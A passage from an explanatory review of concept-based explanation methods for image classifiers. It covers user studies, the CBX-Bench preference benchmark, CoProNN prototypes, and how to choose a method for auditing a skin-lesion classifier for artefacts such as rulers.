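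The measure in the last column also varies by row. For the groups with concepts, the researchers computed the prediction from the concepts that participants had ticked and chose the class with the highest score. This shows what participants would have predicted if they had followed the explanation exactly, but not whether they understood how the weighted sum works.

Afterwards, the participants saw how often explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts matched the model's output, and chose the number they preferred. Sixteen was the most popular choice, at 33 per cent, followed by 8 at 28 per cent and 32 at 21 per cent. Only 6 per cent wanted 64 concepts. Ramaswamy and colleagues conclude that explanations should have no more than 32. Their own recognition results suggest a lower limit, since people who had to look for 32 concepts missed more than 40 per cent of them.

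The study doesn't settle whether attributes are better than examples in general. Its example images were whole photographs rather than prototypes with marked parts, which the bird-app users liked much more. Also, if an explanation lists the concepts the model found, people don't have to search a photograph for 32 objects. They only need to check the listed concepts, which is easier but also makes it easier to agree with a concept that isn't there.

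### Ranking explanations by how convincing they are

*CBX-Bench* (Karadag, Oklan and colleagues, 2026) collected more judgments than either of these studies, but on a narrower question. It compared Label-free CBM, VLG-CBM and CBM-Suite, a more recent bottleneck, on 300 photographs of birds, everyday objects and scenes. The judges, mostly students, saw a photograph, its true class, and two models' predictions, each with up to five concepts. They then chose the more useful explanation or called it a tie. Three judges compared each of the three pairs of models on every photograph, giving 2,700 judgments of 900 comparisons.

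All these models present their concepts as words or phrases, so the study compares methods within one kind of concept. It is relevant to the other kinds because it shows how much one can conclude from a preference.

The three judges often disagreed. All three gave the same answer in 283 of the 900 comparisons (31 per cent), and no two agreed in 109.

The researchers had five multimodal models score each explanation from 1 to 9, so that new methods could be ranked without new human judges. They added up the five scores and rescaled the sum to between 0 and 1. For example, scores of 7, 6, 8, 5 and 7 add up to 33, which becomes (33 − 5) / 40 = 0.7. Where people had preferred one explanation, the combined scores matched their preference 71 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for random rankings. The match rose to 83 per cent on photographs where the human judges had been unanimous.

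| Method on CUB | Explanation score | Species accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| CaBM | 0.71 | 76.9% |
| VLG-CBM | 0.59 | 75.8% |
| CBM-Suite | 0.49 | 86.7% |
| Label-free CBM | 0.49 | 74.3% |
| V2C-CBM | 0.31 | 83.0% |

CaBM, which classifies a written caption of the photograph, came first despite its moderate accuracy. V2C-CBM came last both here and on a set of everyday objects, where it was the most accurate of the five. Karadag and colleagues take this as evidence that the benchmark measures more than accuracy, which seems right. But it doesn't measure faithfulness, and they caution that ranking first does not prove that an explanation is fully faithful.

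The judges saw only the photograph, the class names and the list of concepts, so they could not tell whether the network used those concepts. Suppose a network recognises albatrosses by the open water behind them. One explanation correctly lists "open water" and "horizon". Another lists "hooked beak" and "dark wings", although the scores behind these names respond to the water. A judge who knows about birds would choose the second explanation because it gives better reasons for calling the bird an albatross, and the benchmark would then reward an explanation that hides the network's reliance on the water.

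The instructions for the five models include "concept faithfulness" as a criterion but define it as whether the weights reflect a plausible importance for telling the classes apart. That is again a judgment about birds rather than the network. To test faithfulness, a judge would have to make a change, such as replacing the water with sand, and see whether the prediction changes as the explanation implies.

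### Expected concepts and noticed errors

A similar problem affects a comparison of prototypes with human-defined attributes. *CoProNN* (Chiaburu, Haußer and Bießmann, 2024) describes a post-hoc method that starts from prompts such as "smooth shiny dark brown bee". An image generator turns each prompt into a set of pictures, which serve as prototypes. The method then finds the ten pictures whose embeddings are closest to that of a new photograph. If seven of them are shiny brown bees, that concept scores 0.7.

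The researchers compared the scores with the concepts an expert would expect for each species. The bee *Andrena bicolor*, for instance, is partly fuzzy orange and partly shiny brown, but not yellow with black stripes, so its expected scores are (1, 0, 1). A method that returned (0.1, 0.1, 0.8) would have found only one of the two right concepts, and the cosine similarity between its scores and the expected ones would be 0.78.

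The other methods in the comparison were TCAV and Interpretable Basis Decomposition, which breaks a class's weight vector into directions for labelled concepts. Generated prototypes came closest to the expected concepts for four of five bee species. For five easily distinguished animals, such as zebras and tigers, Interpretable Basis Decomposition usually came closest, with similarities between 0.95 and 1. TCAV's similarities for these animals were between 0.07 and 0.51, perhaps partly because it was built to describe whole classes, not single photographs.

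This measure gives higher scores to explanations that match what an entomologist would say. If the network recognises a species by the flower the insect usually sits on, a faithful explanation would score low. The results are therefore evidence about how plausible the concepts are, much like the rankings in CBX-Bench.

Chiaburu and colleagues also examined whether explanations help people notice wrong predictions, which the other user studies did not measure. Participants identified ten bees using the model's suggestions, two of which were wrong. Those who also saw the explanations accepted 23.5 per cent of the wrong suggestions, compared with 29.3 per cent among those who didn't. They identified 8.2 bees correctly on average, compared with 8.1 in the other group, a difference well within the range of chance. The experiment tested no other kind of explanation, so it can't show whether prototypes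 help people notice errors better than attributes, clusters or phrases do.

### Two questions for choosing a method

Poeta and colleagues recommend choosing a method based on whether the developer can change the model and whether concept labels are available. The answers narrow the choice roughly as follows.

| | Concept labels exist | No concept labels |
|---|---|---|
| The model has to stay as it is | Probes and TCAV | Discovery methods such as ACE, ICE and CRAFT |
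| The developer can change the model | Concept bottleneck models | Prototype networks, or bottlenecks with discovered or written concepts |

Suppose a hospital uses a classifier for skin lesions, and a dermatologist suspects that it reacts to rulers. Doctors often lay a ruler next to a lesion that worries them, so the classifier could use rulers as a cue for melanoma. The hospital wants to know about the classifier it already uses, so it can't change the model. There are no labels for rulers yet, but anyone can recognise a ruler, and labelling a few hundred images would take an afternoon. TCAV is therefore the method that fits this case.

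The auditor should collect photographs with and without rulers, with the same mix of diagnoses in both sets, so that the probe doesn't learn to recognise melanomas instead of rulers.

She could also skip the probe and add a ruler to 200 photographs of harmless moles. If the average predicted probability of melanoma rises from 0.10 to 0.35, the classifier depends on something about the ruler. As a control, she could add a plain white strip of the same size. If the strip has the same effect, the ruler's markings aren't causing the rise. This test answers the question more directly than any concept explanation, but she can run it only because she already knows what to look for.

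**An unknown artefact.** Suppose the classifier does worse at a second hospital and nobody knows why. The model again has to stay as it is, but nobody can label examples of an unknown cause. The questions lead to a discovery method, which would look for recurring directions in the classifier's latent space and rank them by their effect on the melanoma score.

One of the strongest directions might be most active in photographs with dark corners, which some cameras produce. The auditor can then hypothesise that the direction represents dark corners. To test this, she can label some photographs, or darken the corners of others, and continue as she did with the ruler. The artefact is now a known one, so the hospital ends up using two kinds of concepts, one after the other.

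The search could also find nothing. If the classifier relies on traces of image compression, as Hoffmann and colleagues' prototype networks did, the photographs with the highest activations may look normal. If all the photographs in the search come from one hospital, a cue that differs only between hospitals won't stand out. It would be better to include images from both hospitals and repeat the search to see which directions recur.

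The answer to "can the model be changed?" is the same in both cases, and the difference in labels reflects a difference in what the auditor knows. The guidelines cover neither this nor the purpose of the explanation. A prototype network that classified skin lesions might please the doctors, but it would be a new model and could not show why the old one fails.

TCAV and the discovery methods need access to the classifier's embeddings, and TCAV also needs its gradients. If the manufacturer provides only predictions, the auditor can't use these methods but can still test the classifier by editing photographs.

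CLIP can label any image for any phrase, so whether a dataset has labels is no longer a yes-or-no question. A developer who treated CLIP's labels as equivalent to human labels would have built the concept bottleneck for Derm7pt that got worse when someone corrected it.
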